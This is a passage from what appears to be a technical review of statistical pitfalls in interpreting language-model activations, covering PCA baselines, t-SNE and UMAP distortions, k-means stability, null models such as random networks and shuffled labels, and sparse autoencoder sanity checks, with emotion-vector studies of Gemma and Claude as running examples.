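The independent vectors are the more natural choice for a list of emotions, but they set too low a baseline, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the random vectors were spread evenly over only 50 dimensions, the first component would explain almost 5% of the variance. A single oversized coordinate can raise that share much further. In the earlier invented example, one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 2,047 have a standard deviation of 1, so that coordinate holds 900/(900 + 2047), or 31%, of the variance,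 which is more than Gemma's valence axis.

A match in explained variance between two models is also weak evidence. Hollowell counts the agreement between Gemma's 26.7% and Claude's 27% among the replication's strongest quantitative results, but the averaged token embeddings alone give 23.1% for the first component and 14.5% for the second. A larger share also doesn't mean a better match with human ratings. In layers 12 to 21 of Gemma, the first component explains 35% on average and correlates with valence at 0.48. In layers 27 to 34, it explains 27% and correlates at 0.74.

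When a set of concepts is small, the first few components always explain a large share of the variance. Six points span at most five dimensions after subtracting the mean, so the first component explains at least 20% of the variance and the first two at least 40%. For the six emotions in their study of text and images, Xing and colleagues found that the first component explained 30% to 46% and the first two explained 55% to 75%. These figures are above the minimums, but if six random vectors varied evenly over just 20 dimensions, the first component would explain nearly 40% on average and the first two a little over 60%, which is in the middle of the observed ranges. The percentages alone therefore don't show that the six emotions have a low-dimensional structure.

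### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, uses a simulation instead of formulas. The researcher shuffles each coordinate separately among the points, which preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The researcher then repeats the PCA on many shuffled versions and keeps a component only if it explains more variance than, say, 95% of the components with the same rank in the shuffled data. The oversized coordinate would fail this test because it would still account for about 31% of the variance after shuffling. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of simulated neural circuits, used 10,000 shuffles to test how much variance its components explained.

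Shuffling also destroys the order of the points, so the test is unsuitable for sequences. About eight principal components of a purely random walk with 171 positions would pass it. For layers, tokens or checkpoints, the null model has to keep the running sum and randomize only the steps, as *Progressive Cramming* does.

Passing Horn's test doesn't show what a component represents. *Somatosensory omissions reveal action‐related predictive processing*, a study of brain recordings, used the test to keep 16 components, then picked the relevant ones by where they peaked on the scalp.

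The arch can also appear without an explicit sequence. If the similarity of two emotions depended only on how close they were in valence, the first component would be valence and the second an arch, with very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions at one end and neutral ones at the other. People may rate strong feelings of both kinds as more activated, so this component could be mistaken for arousal. Hollowell found a correlation of −0.02 between Gemma's second component and human pleasantness ratings, but this doesn't rule out an arch, because a symmetrical arch has no linear correlation with valence. The words at the component's extremes are better evidence. "Playful" and "outraged" are together at one end, as they would be in an arch, but "serene" and "depressed" are at the other, where an arch would have neutral emotions. So the second component is probably not just an arch produced by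 valence. Fitting a parabola to the two components would show how much of the second the arch explains.

### Unstable axes and arbitrary signs

As the short word lists showed, Gemma's second and third components are close enough in variance to rotate into each other. A formula gives the size of such a rotation. If two components have variances a and b, and sampling error adds a covariance e between them, the axes turn by an angle φ, where

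tan 2φ = 2e/(a − b)

For n independent points from a normal distribution, e is typically about √(ab/n). Gemma's second and third components explain 13.4% and 11.6%, which gives e = 0.95 percentage points and a rotation of about 23 degrees. The first and second components, at 26.7% and 13.4%, would typically rotate by only 6 degrees. A researcher can therefore name the first axis with some confidence, but should describe the second and third together as a plane.

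The sign of each component is also arbitrary. If a list of positions is an eigenvector, so is the same list with every sign reversed, and which one the software returns has no meaning. Hollowell fixed the signs in advance with anchor words, so that "furious" and "ecstatic" would be positive on the second component and "calm" and "serene" would be negative.

Using one sign convention for the whole network doesn't stop the principal axes from rotating between layers. With such a convention, the second component's correlation with human arousal ratings was 0.47 at layer 17, −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. At layer 26, most of the information about arousal was in the third component, and the best mixture of the second and third still correlated with arousal at 0.71. A plot of the second component alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the model lost its representation of arousal and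 rebuilt it. Averaging the signed correlations over layers would have canceled some of them out, and averaging their absolute values would have hidden the reversals. Measuring how well the second and third components together predict arousal at each layer avoids both problems.

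## Clusters and maps drawn by t-SNE, UMAP and k-means

A plot of the first two principal components leaves out about 60% of the variance among Gemma's emotion vectors. t-SNE and UMAP, the most common alternatives to PCA for drawing such plots, use all the dimensions to work out which points are neighbors, then draw a map that keeps neighbors together as far as possible. The map usually shows separate clusters of points. The clusters often correspond to real structure in the data, but their sizes, the gaps between them and their arrangement may not.

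### What the two methods optimize

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. If d(i, j) is the distance between points i and j, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbor is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)²/2σ<sub>i</sub>²) / (sum of the same expression over all the other points)

The program sets the width σ<sub>i</sub> separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbors, called the perplexity, which the researcher chooses. It then averages the two directions to get one value p for each pair of points, and computes a matching value q, proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), from the pair's distance on the page. Finally, it moves the points on the page to reduce the sum of p log(p/q) over all pairs.

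This sum grows quickly when close neighbors end up far apart on the page. For distant points, p is almost zero. The exponential is about 0.000004 at five widths and even smaller at ten, so the sum barely depends on which of two distant clusters is farther away in the original data.

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors, then pulls linked points together and pushes all points apart. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that UMAP's pull is stronger than t-SNE's, which makes its clusters more compact. Some of the white space on a UMAP plot therefore comes from the method rather than the data.

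Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Because t-SNE adapts its kernel width to the local density, it tends to draw tight and loose clusters at similar sizes. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) describes work showing that UMAP also spreads out dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. A map may show a large cluster of sad words only because the list has many of them.

### Why a gap can be almost empty of meaning

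The silhouette score, a common measure of how well groups are separated, is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is a point's average distance to the other points in its own group and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. If points in the same group are at distance 1 from one another and points in different groups are at distance 2, the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

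Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 = 10.05 within groups and √104 = 10.20 between them, and the silhouette score falls to 0.015. But t-SNE draws the same map, because the extra 100 multiplies every exponential in the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor, which cancels in the division. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that a perfectly separated map can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters.

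The same property can help t-SNE find real groups in noisy data, because independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. A gap on the map may therefore correspond to a real difference, but its width doesn't show how large the difference is.

When all the distances between points are nearly equal, tiny changes to them can produce a very different t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got very different maps, including clustered ones. They designed the changes to mislead, so this is a worst case. They also tested 2,225 BBC news articles, which the language model RoBERTa had converted to 1,024-dimensional vectors. Adding 220 carefully placed points halved the silhouette score of the articles' five topics on the t-SNE map, while adding 1,100 distant outliers did not lower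 it. t-SNE had absorbed the outliers into the existing clusters, so the map is also a poor tool for finding unusual activations.

In another test, adding a single point at the mean of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions destroyed two clear clusters, because the added point became the nearest neighbor of most of the others. A researcher could do this by accident when adding the average vector to a map as a reference point.

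Both methods can also split connected data into false clusters, as they did with parts of a mammoth when *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* applied them to a three-dimensional model of the animal. De Bodt and colleagues describe a similar problem with genetic data, where a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. A mixed emotion such as "nostalgic" could likewise appear inside one family and make the boundary look sharper than it is. Conversely, *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents real datasets in which t-SNE hides strong clusters, even after tuning.

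### How much the maps distort

The best measurements come from biology, where researchers use these maps to sort cells by gene activity. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors before and after reducing the data to two dimensions. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no overlap, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbors are the same. The ranking of cell types by distance from one another had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the original ranking. Among groups of cells that had been equally far apart, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance grew 4-fold to 200-fold.

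Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their two measures, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as t-SNE and UMAP. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. When they instead predicted each cell's type from its neighbors on the map, they were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% of the time with the elephant or PCA. Still, every method kept fewer than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbors in the original data.

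Lause and colleagues are right that the maps are not arbitrary, but both sides agree that the maps distort distances. So if a map of emotion vectors shows joy and anger as separate groups, with joy closer to calm than to anger, it is better evidence for the separate groups than for the relative distances.

Maps of language-model vectors show a similar mixture. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia. UMAP and t-SNE both produced clusters for recognizable topics such as video games and mathematics, while the first two principal components held less than 7% of the variance and showed little structure. UMAP emphasized broad topics and t-SNE smaller ones, such as individual countries, so the number of visible clusters depended on the method. The colors on the UMAP map mark clusters that an algorithm found on that same map, so their neatness is not evidence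 of separation.

### The starting layout

Both t-SNE and UMAP improve an initial arrangement of points in small steps. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman sampled 7,000 points from a circle with a little noise. From a random start, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP drew a tangled web with several tears. Both recovered the circle when t-SNE started from a PCA plot and UMAP started from a layout computed from the neighbor graph (a spectral start).

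They then repeated an earlier comparison on three collections of cells. The table gives the range of two correlations across the three collections. The first is between distances in the data and distances on the map. The second is between the positions of cells in a map of a subsample and their positions in a map of the full data.

| Method | Start | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
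| UMAP | Spectral | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| UMAP | Random | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| t-SNE | PCA | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| t-SNE | Random | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |

The initial layout mattered much more than the choice between t-SNE and UMAP. The earlier comparison had started UMAP from a spectral layout and t-SNE from a random one, and had credited UMAP with preserving large-scale structure better. The belief that UMAP is better at this persists in work on language models. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, chose UMAP over t-SNE for activations from GPT-2 and LLaMA because it "better maintains global relationships".

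*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. UMAP's steps mostly make local changes, so they preserve the large-scale arrangement of a good initialization but can't recover that arrangement from a random one. Running UMAP longer doesn't help, since *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) found that randomly initialized UMAP was still substantially worse after it had converged.

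A good starting layout is therefore the sensible default, but it also makes repeated runs agree. To test whether an arrangement depends on the starting layout, the researcher has to change that layout as well as the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The researcher also needs to vary the perplexity in t-SNE or the number of neighbors in UMAP. Chari and Pachter found that changing this setting from 5 to 50 could make whole populations of cells appear in one condition and not the other.

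### The ten families of emotion

K-means divides points into groups rather than drawing a map. It picks k centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats those two steps until nothing changes. It returns k groups even from a featureless cloud, and they can look convincing. For example, if k is 2 and the points come from a single bell curve, k-means splits the curve in the middle, and the two group averages account for 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance.

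Sofroniew and colleagues used k-means to sort Claude's 171 emotion vectors into ten families, and Hollowell did the same with Gemma's. Hollowell ran it with 50 seeds and compared the results with the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index, R, is the share of all pairs of items on which two partitions agree, by putting the pair either together or apart in both. The adjusted version subtracts the agreement E expected by chance from clusters of the same sizes:

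adjusted Rand index = (R − E)/(1 − E)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The adjustment matters because a partition into ten clusters usually puts most pairs of points in different clusters, so even unrelated partitions agree on many pairs. With the cluster sizes Hollowell reports, two random partitions would agree on 79% of pairs.

The mean index between seeds was 0.686, and the lowest was 0.467. With these cluster sizes, 0.686 means that two emotions in the same cluster in one run have about a 72% chance of being together in another. Hollowell describes the mean as about a third of the assignments changing, but the index is calculated from pairs of emotions, not individual assignments.

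Agreement with Claude's published families averaged 0.660 over the 50 seeds, nearly the same as the agreement between two runs on Gemma, so changing the model changes the families about as much as changing the seed does. The partition that Hollowell prints, from seed 0, has a lower agreement of 0.547, so a reader who compared only the two printed lists would overestimate how much the models differ.

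The families that do match are the ones that stay stable across seeds. Hollowell measured the match as the number of emotions in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. This ratio was 0.83 for Exuberant Joy, 0.68 for Hostile Anger, 0.63 for Fear and Overwhelm, and lower for the rest. The emotions that move most between clusters include "infatuated", "embarrassed" and "bored". "Infatuated" has a cosine of 0.55 with "aroused" and no more than 0.28 with anything else, so its family depends on a single neighbor.

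Nearest neighbors in the full space avoid this problem because they don't depend on a seed or a choice of k. "Joyful" is closest to "happy" (cosine 0.977), and "compassionate" is closest to "empathetic" (0.965). These results still depend on the stories and the word list, but they don't require a boundary between families.

Hollowell also measures how tight each cluster is by counting how many of an emotion's ten nearest neighbors belong to its own cluster. The average is 76%, and Hostile Anger scores 95%. Hollowell takes the lowest score, 28% for Weary Lethargy, as a sign that the cluster is loose. But Weary Lethargy has only four members, so each can have at most three of its ten neighbors inside the cluster, and 28% is close to the maximum of 30%. The 12 words for astonishment, which score 45%, are a better example of a loose cluster.

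### Comparing clusters with a single cloud

Stability across seeds isn't proof that clusters exist. If k-means splits a long, featureless cloud in two, it makes nearly the same cut every time, because the longest axis determines where the cut goes. Agreement between a clustering and a map is also weak evidence. Chari and Pachter point out that common software packages give the clustering and mapping algorithms the same neighbor graph, so the two are likely to agree even if the graph is misleading.

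A better comparison is with a single Gaussian cloud that has the same covariance as the data. This cloud has the same principal components and variances but no clusters. For the emotion study, the researcher would draw 171 artificial vectors from it, run k-means with 50 seeds, record the silhouette score and the adjusted Rand index, and repeat this many times. If the real vectors score no higher, the ten families are convenient divisions of a continuous space. Running UMAP on the same artificial vectors shows how many islands it produces from data without clusters.

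Higher scores than the Gaussian cloud's would not show that there are ten families. The list contains near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared", and enough of these close pairs could raise the scores even if there were no larger groups. The researcher could merge the near-synonyms first and see whether the difference remains.

All these measurements should be made in the original space. De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering or other numerical analysis on two-dimensional maps, and recommend reporting the fraction of nearest neighbors that a map preserves when the argument relies heavily on the map.

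### Maps drawn with the help of labels

Supervised methods use labels to draw the map and are designed to separate the classes. When there are more dimensions than points, a linear projection can usually separate even random classes, just as a linear probe can, so a clean separation of the training items is then no evidence about the model.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such maps in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. They took 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words that people associate with 26 emotions, and described each word by thousands of features extracted from the activations of Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3 8B. They then arranged the words in three dimensions with CEBRA, a neural network that learns to place items with the same label close together, using the 26 emotions as labels. In three of the four maps, there were more features than words.

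The maps show distinct clusters of emotions, which the training was meant to produce. Wu and colleagues also found that each of the three dimensions correlated significantly with human ratings of valence and arousal, and concluded that these two properties underpin the models' emotion space. This finding is not directly circular, because the training did not use the ratings.

But the labels indirectly carry information about valence, since words associated with joy are mostly pleasant and words associated with fear mostly aren't. Suppose the categories account for half the variance in valence and the network places each category at random. A dimension's correlation with valence would then typically be about 0.14, positive or negative. With the 7,178 rated English words, any correlation stronger than about 0.05 passes the study's significance test. Because the test treats the words as independent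 when the effective sample is closer to 26 categories, the size of the correlations is much more informative here than their significance.

Wu and colleagues also report better evidence that doesn't depend on reducing the dimensions. They trained models to predict the ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from their features, and tested them on words left out of the training. The predictions correlated far more with the real ratings than with shuffled ones. This supports the claim that the features contain information about valence and arousal, but not the claim that these are the main axes of the space.

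They also shuffled the category labels in the unreduced space, and the real categories clustered more tightly in every configuration. But they had chosen up to ten core words for each emotion because the words' features resembled those of the emotion's name. That selection makes some clustering likely in advance, so the test is less convincing than it looks.

To test the map itself, the researcher would have to leave out whole emotions, for example by training the network on 20 of the categories and then placing the words for the other six. If "relief" words landed near the pleasant emotions even though the network was not trained on that label, the arrangement would have to come from the features. Leaving out individual words is an easier test to pass, because the network has already learned where their category goes.

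## Comparing a trained network with random networks and shuffled labels

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had not corrected for the fact that a scanner measures thousands of places at once, a few of which will match almost any pattern by chance.

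*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks, with a randomly weighted network in place of the fish. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the full analysis still returns an explanation, that explanation is not evidence of learning. In one demonstration, a randomly weighted version of the language model BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its principal components correlated with the sentiment of the sentences at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of components would remove these correlations, but such a correction doesn't help with effects that are far above chance and still no larger than in a random network.

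### Counting the random networks that do as well

To find such cases, the researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and runs the same analysis on the real network and on B null networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the real network as one of the B + 1 networks. If training made no difference to the score, the real network would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). Counting it this way keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any B.

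With B = 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The real network has to score higher than all 20 to get below 0.05, because a single null score at least as high as its own raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. With B = 100, the smallest p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four null networks score at least as high as the real one (5/101 is 0.0495).

Using more null networks makes real differences easier to detect. Suppose the trained network scores higher than 98% of all possible random networks. The test then gives p < 0.05 about two-thirds of the time with B = 20 random networks, and 95% of the time with B = 100.

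### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

The first task was to predict whether a film review is positive. The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes on the trained BERT were much more accurate than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly more accurate than probes on the random networks. The gap between trained and random networks tended to grow in later layers.

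Random networks probably do well here because they still give each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence depends on which words are in it. A probe can then learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review. Each probe also had only 900 training sentences for BERT's 768 coordinates, which makes overfitting easy and could have hidden some of the trained network's advantage.

The second task was to label each word in 500 sentences with its part of speech. The trained network's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work, and only those layers beat the random networks. The trained network's advantage over the random networks was much smaller than its advantage over always guessing the most common label.

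In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using activations from the small language model Pythia-160m. This time the null networks kept the trained token embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). Random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores.

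An improvement of 25 standard deviations isn't necessarily large. If the random networks' R² had a standard deviation of 0.004, it would be a gain of 0.1. The R² values are more informative, and they suggest that most of the readable geography was present before the first layer.

The model may still have learned the geography, because Pythia's embeddings are also trained. The experiment tests what the trained layers add to those embeddings, so it doesn't show whether the geography was learned. Randomizing the embeddings too would show how much a probe can get just from place names that share tokens.

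### What each null model tests

The choice of null model determines what a researcher can conclude from beating it.

| Null model | What stays the same | What a higher real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | All the activations | The activations contain information about the labels |
| Coordinates permuted separately for each condition | The set of values within each activation | Different conditions share directions |
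| Random rotation | All distances and angles | The result depends on particular coordinates, or on how two spaces line up |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The token embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| Fully random weights | The architecture and the input texts | Training matters |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training adds something |

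None of these comparisons requires training a new language model, but partly trained checkpoints are available only if the developer saved them. Shuffling labels and rotating activations don't require running the model again.

In the emotion study, shuffling the human valence ratings among the 45 rated words gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Gemma's valence correlation of 0.72 is nearly five standard deviations from zero, so it passes this test easily. But the averaged token embeddings also pass, because their correlation of 0.48 is more than three standard deviations from zero. Shuffling the ratings therefore can't show that Gemma's layers contribute anything. A comparison with a version of Gemma that has random layers and trained embeddings could show this. Hollowell's embedding baseline is a rough substitute for that version, and Gemma's layers add 0.24 to the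 baseline's correlation.

Outperforming a network with fully random weights is also weak evidence. Only the trained model has learned from English text, so it may score higher on almost any list of words. A higher score on emotion words would therefore not show that emotions have a special geometry. But if a random network does produce the claimed pattern, this shows that the pattern can arise without training, as when random unembeddings gave the same simplices as Gemma's.

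### Why a rotation often tests nothing

A rotation leaves the dot product of any two vectors unchanged, even though it changes the coordinates of the activations. In the invented example, the centered vector for joyful was (2, 3) and the one for calm was (1, −2). A quarter turn moves them to (−3, 2) and (2, 1). Before and after the turn, the dot product is −4, the squared lengths are 13 and 5, and the cosine is −0.50.

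Rotations preserve distances and angles, so anything computed from these stays the same, including the explained variance of principal components, silhouette scores and the best k-means clustering. If a researcher uses B rotations as the null networks, every null score equals the real one and p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1, however striking the pattern is. The test therefore can't distinguish real structure of this kind from spurious structure.

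Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual coordinates, such as the claim that one neuron responds only to joy. They are also useful for testing whether two sets of vectors line up. For example, a researcher can test whether emotion vectors from stories point the same way as those from photographs by rotating only one of the sets.

### Matching the null model to the measure

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used different null models for different measures. Their language models had to learn whether "left" or "right" was correct for each of four made-up words. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that has learned that the answers reverse together can change its answers for the other three words after one error. Zeng and Wang asked whether the activations represent the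 current set of rules, which they call the context, in the same way across situations.

They divided the activations into eight conditions by context, response and reward. They first tested whether a classifier could tell two groups of four conditions apart, comparing its accuracy with its accuracy on shuffled labels. In a harder test, they trained the classifier on three conditions from each group and tested it on the two left out. They compared this accuracy with the accuracy after permuting the coordinates of the activations, using a different permutation for each condition. This keeps the activations within a condition similar to one another but removes the directions that the conditions share.

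Shuffled labels would have been too weak a null model for the second measure. If the eight conditions are tight clusters in random positions, with no common direction for context, a classifier trained on six of them will usually put each remaining cluster entirely on one side or the other, so its accuracy may be 0%, 50% or 100% by chance. With shuffled labels, its accuracy stays near 50%, so a chance result of 100% would be mistaken for evidence of a common direction.

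When the pipeline applies PCA first, permuting the coordinates probably makes chance similarities between directions too small. PCA concentrates the variance in a few coordinates, and permuting the coordinates differently for each condition spreads the variance over more of them, so the null data effectively have more dimensions than the real data.

Zeng and Wang's main comparison depends less on this. The directions for context had an average cosine of 0.50 across pairs of words in sessions where a model applied the reversed rules to words it had not yet seen under them, and 0.41 in other sessions. Both figures come from the same analysis, and they tested the difference by shuffling which sessions belonged to which group.

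### 141 hypotheses about models of cells

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how often a result can pass one null model and fail another. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Many were about whether the geometry of the gene vectors reveals which genes regulate which. The usual score was the gain in AUROC over a baseline, and a result passed if its score exceeded 95% of the null scores.

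The weakest null model shuffled each coordinate separately among the genes, as parallel analysis does. Others shuffled the labels for which genes regulate each other, in some cases only among gene pairs with similar coexpression (the degree to which their activity rises and falls together). The coexpression control matters because coexpressed genes tend to have similar vectors whether or not one regulates the other. One distance measure improved AUROC by 0.017, but by only 0.008 under this control, and the improvement was no longer significant in two of the three tissue datasets.

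At least 15 hypotheses showed AUROC gains above 0.03 that disappeared under stricter null models. A measure called bridge curvature improved AUROC in all 24 tests, by 0.079 on average, but did not pass the stricter null models in any of the six combinations of tissue and data split. Another measure improved AUROC by 0.112, one of the largest effects in the study, but passed in only one of the six combinations.

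The best-supported measure combined scGPT's geometry with a database of which genes activate or repress others. It gained 0.094 and passed everywhere. As the AI system added more biological annotations, the gain rose to 0.134, but passes fell to zero out of nine. The null scores had also risen, because the annotations overlapped with what the null versions kept.

Of the 141 hypotheses, about 27 passed their main null model. Fewer than 15, or roughly 10%, passed when Kendiukhov compared each with the highest threshold from any null model.

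A null model can be harder to beat without being a better test. The gene vectors formed more loops than the coordinate-shuffled vectors in 11 of scGPT's 12 layers for one lung dataset, and in all 12 for the other two datasets. Kendiukhov then linked each gene to its nearest neighbors and randomly rewired the links, keeping each gene's number of links the same. Against this null model, the loops were significant in none of 24 tests. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbors. However, random rewiring also creates many loops, because it breaks up the small triangles that fill in a network of neighbors. Real data could therefore fail this test even if their loops were meaningful.

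None of the five types of control uses a version of scGPT with random weights. The results that passed the controls show structure beyond what the shuffles preserve, but some of it could come from the gene activity data in the model's input.

### Readable features in random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its units are called latents, and the hope is that each one stands for a single concept. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, researchers often have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most. They then test whether the description predicts where else the latent is active.

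In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. Some versions kept the trained embeddings, and others had no trained weights. In the largest model, automated interpretability scores were about as high for the random networks as for the trained one. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that the scores distinguish trained from random networks when the networks have one layer.

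As a further control, Heap and colleagues took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The descriptions then scored close to chance. A random network still gives each token the same starting vector every time, which is apparently enough to produce latents that are easy to describe.

The mathematics is simple for a single layer without a nonlinearity. If an input x is a sum of a few dictionary directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

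Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries are active, but the directions are now WD instead of D. In small simulations, random networks with a nonlinearity seemed to make their inputs even sparser.

The latents themselves did differ. In one random network, the three strongest examples for a latent all contained the word "tasks". The language model described the latent as responding to nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs, often in a professional context, but it may have been detecting only that one word. Heap and colleagues measured how varied each latent's tokens were using entropy, which is 0 bits if a latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, while in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise. Only the trained model had many latents that responded to a variety of tokens and still fitted their descriptions.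 The average score does not show this difference, and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. They also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Explained variance is therefore a poor measure of whether an autoencoder has found the true directions.

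On Gemma 2 2B, they report that autoencoders with partly random components did about as well as normal ones in how well descriptions fitted (0.87 against 0.90), in predicting concepts from single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and in editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). This comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the closest matches in description and editing come from a version whose dictionary directions could move during training, provided they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have cosines of around 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance and this version could still learn a lot.

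When the dictionary was completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with about 0.73 for the normal autoencoder. For another type of autoencoder, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The exception was the single-latent test, where the fixed dictionary matched the normal one at 0.70 at one setting. That test picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, so some will fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

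### When a random network does as well

One could object that random networks are an unfair comparison because they preserve information about the input. A random layer keeps different words distinct and roughly preserves which inputs are similar, so the information a probe finds in a random network is real. If a probe does no better on a trained network, that network may still contain the information and use it.

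*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the early and late layers of BERT contain information about parts of speech even though they did not beat the random networks. Much of that information comes from the words themselves. Similarly, sentiment can be read from BERT's activations more accurately than by guessing, which is enough to show that the information is there. Showing that BERT's layers have worked out the sentiment requires a gain over random networks, and the gain in the sentiment experiment was not significant.

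Two networks can contain different information even when probes on them are equally accurate. A probe on a random network might reach 80% accuracy from word counts, while a probe on a trained network reaches 80% from other information and gets different sentences wrong. A researcher can check for this by training one probe on both networks' activations together. If it does better on new sentences than a probe trained on the random network alone, the trained network contains information that the random one lacks.

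A researcher can also choose a task that word counts can't solve. For example, pairing Paris and Tokyo with France and Japan gives four statements, two true and two false. The two true statements together contain the same words as the two false ones, so a linear probe on the average token embeddings must give both pairs the same total score. It therefore can't rank both true statements above both false ones. A network has to combine the city with the country to separate true from false. Random layers might do a little of this by accident, so the researcher should still test them, but a clear gain over them would be good evidence that the trained layers have learned to do it.

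## Geometry inherited from text, and whether the model uses it

A pattern can pass tests against random networks and shuffled labels even when the model's layers contribute little to it, because the word counts in the training text may already have the same shape. The best-understood case is the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues showed that it follows from how often month names appear near one another.

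### From word counts to a circle

They began with static word embeddings, where the link between text and geometry is simple enough to calculate. Let P<sub>i</sub> be the frequency of word i, and P<sub>ij</sub> the frequency with which words i and j appear within 16 words of each other. The co-occurrence matrix M\* has the entries

M\*<sub>ij</sub> = (P<sub>ij</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>) / [½(P<sub>ij</sub> + P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>)]

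An entry of the matrix M\* is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and it can range from −2 (never together) to 2. Word2vec, a standard method for training word embeddings, approximately factorizes this matrix by giving the words vectors whose dot products come as close to its entries as the number of dimensions allows.

The central assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and March then have the same entry in M\* as June and August.

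An invented example with the four seasons shows why this produces a circle.

| Pair of words | Co-occurrence relative to chance | Entry in M\* | After subtracting the mean vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A season with itself | 4 times | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Neighboring seasons | 2.33 times | 0.8 | 0 |
| Opposite seasons | 1.5 times | 0.4 | −0.4 |

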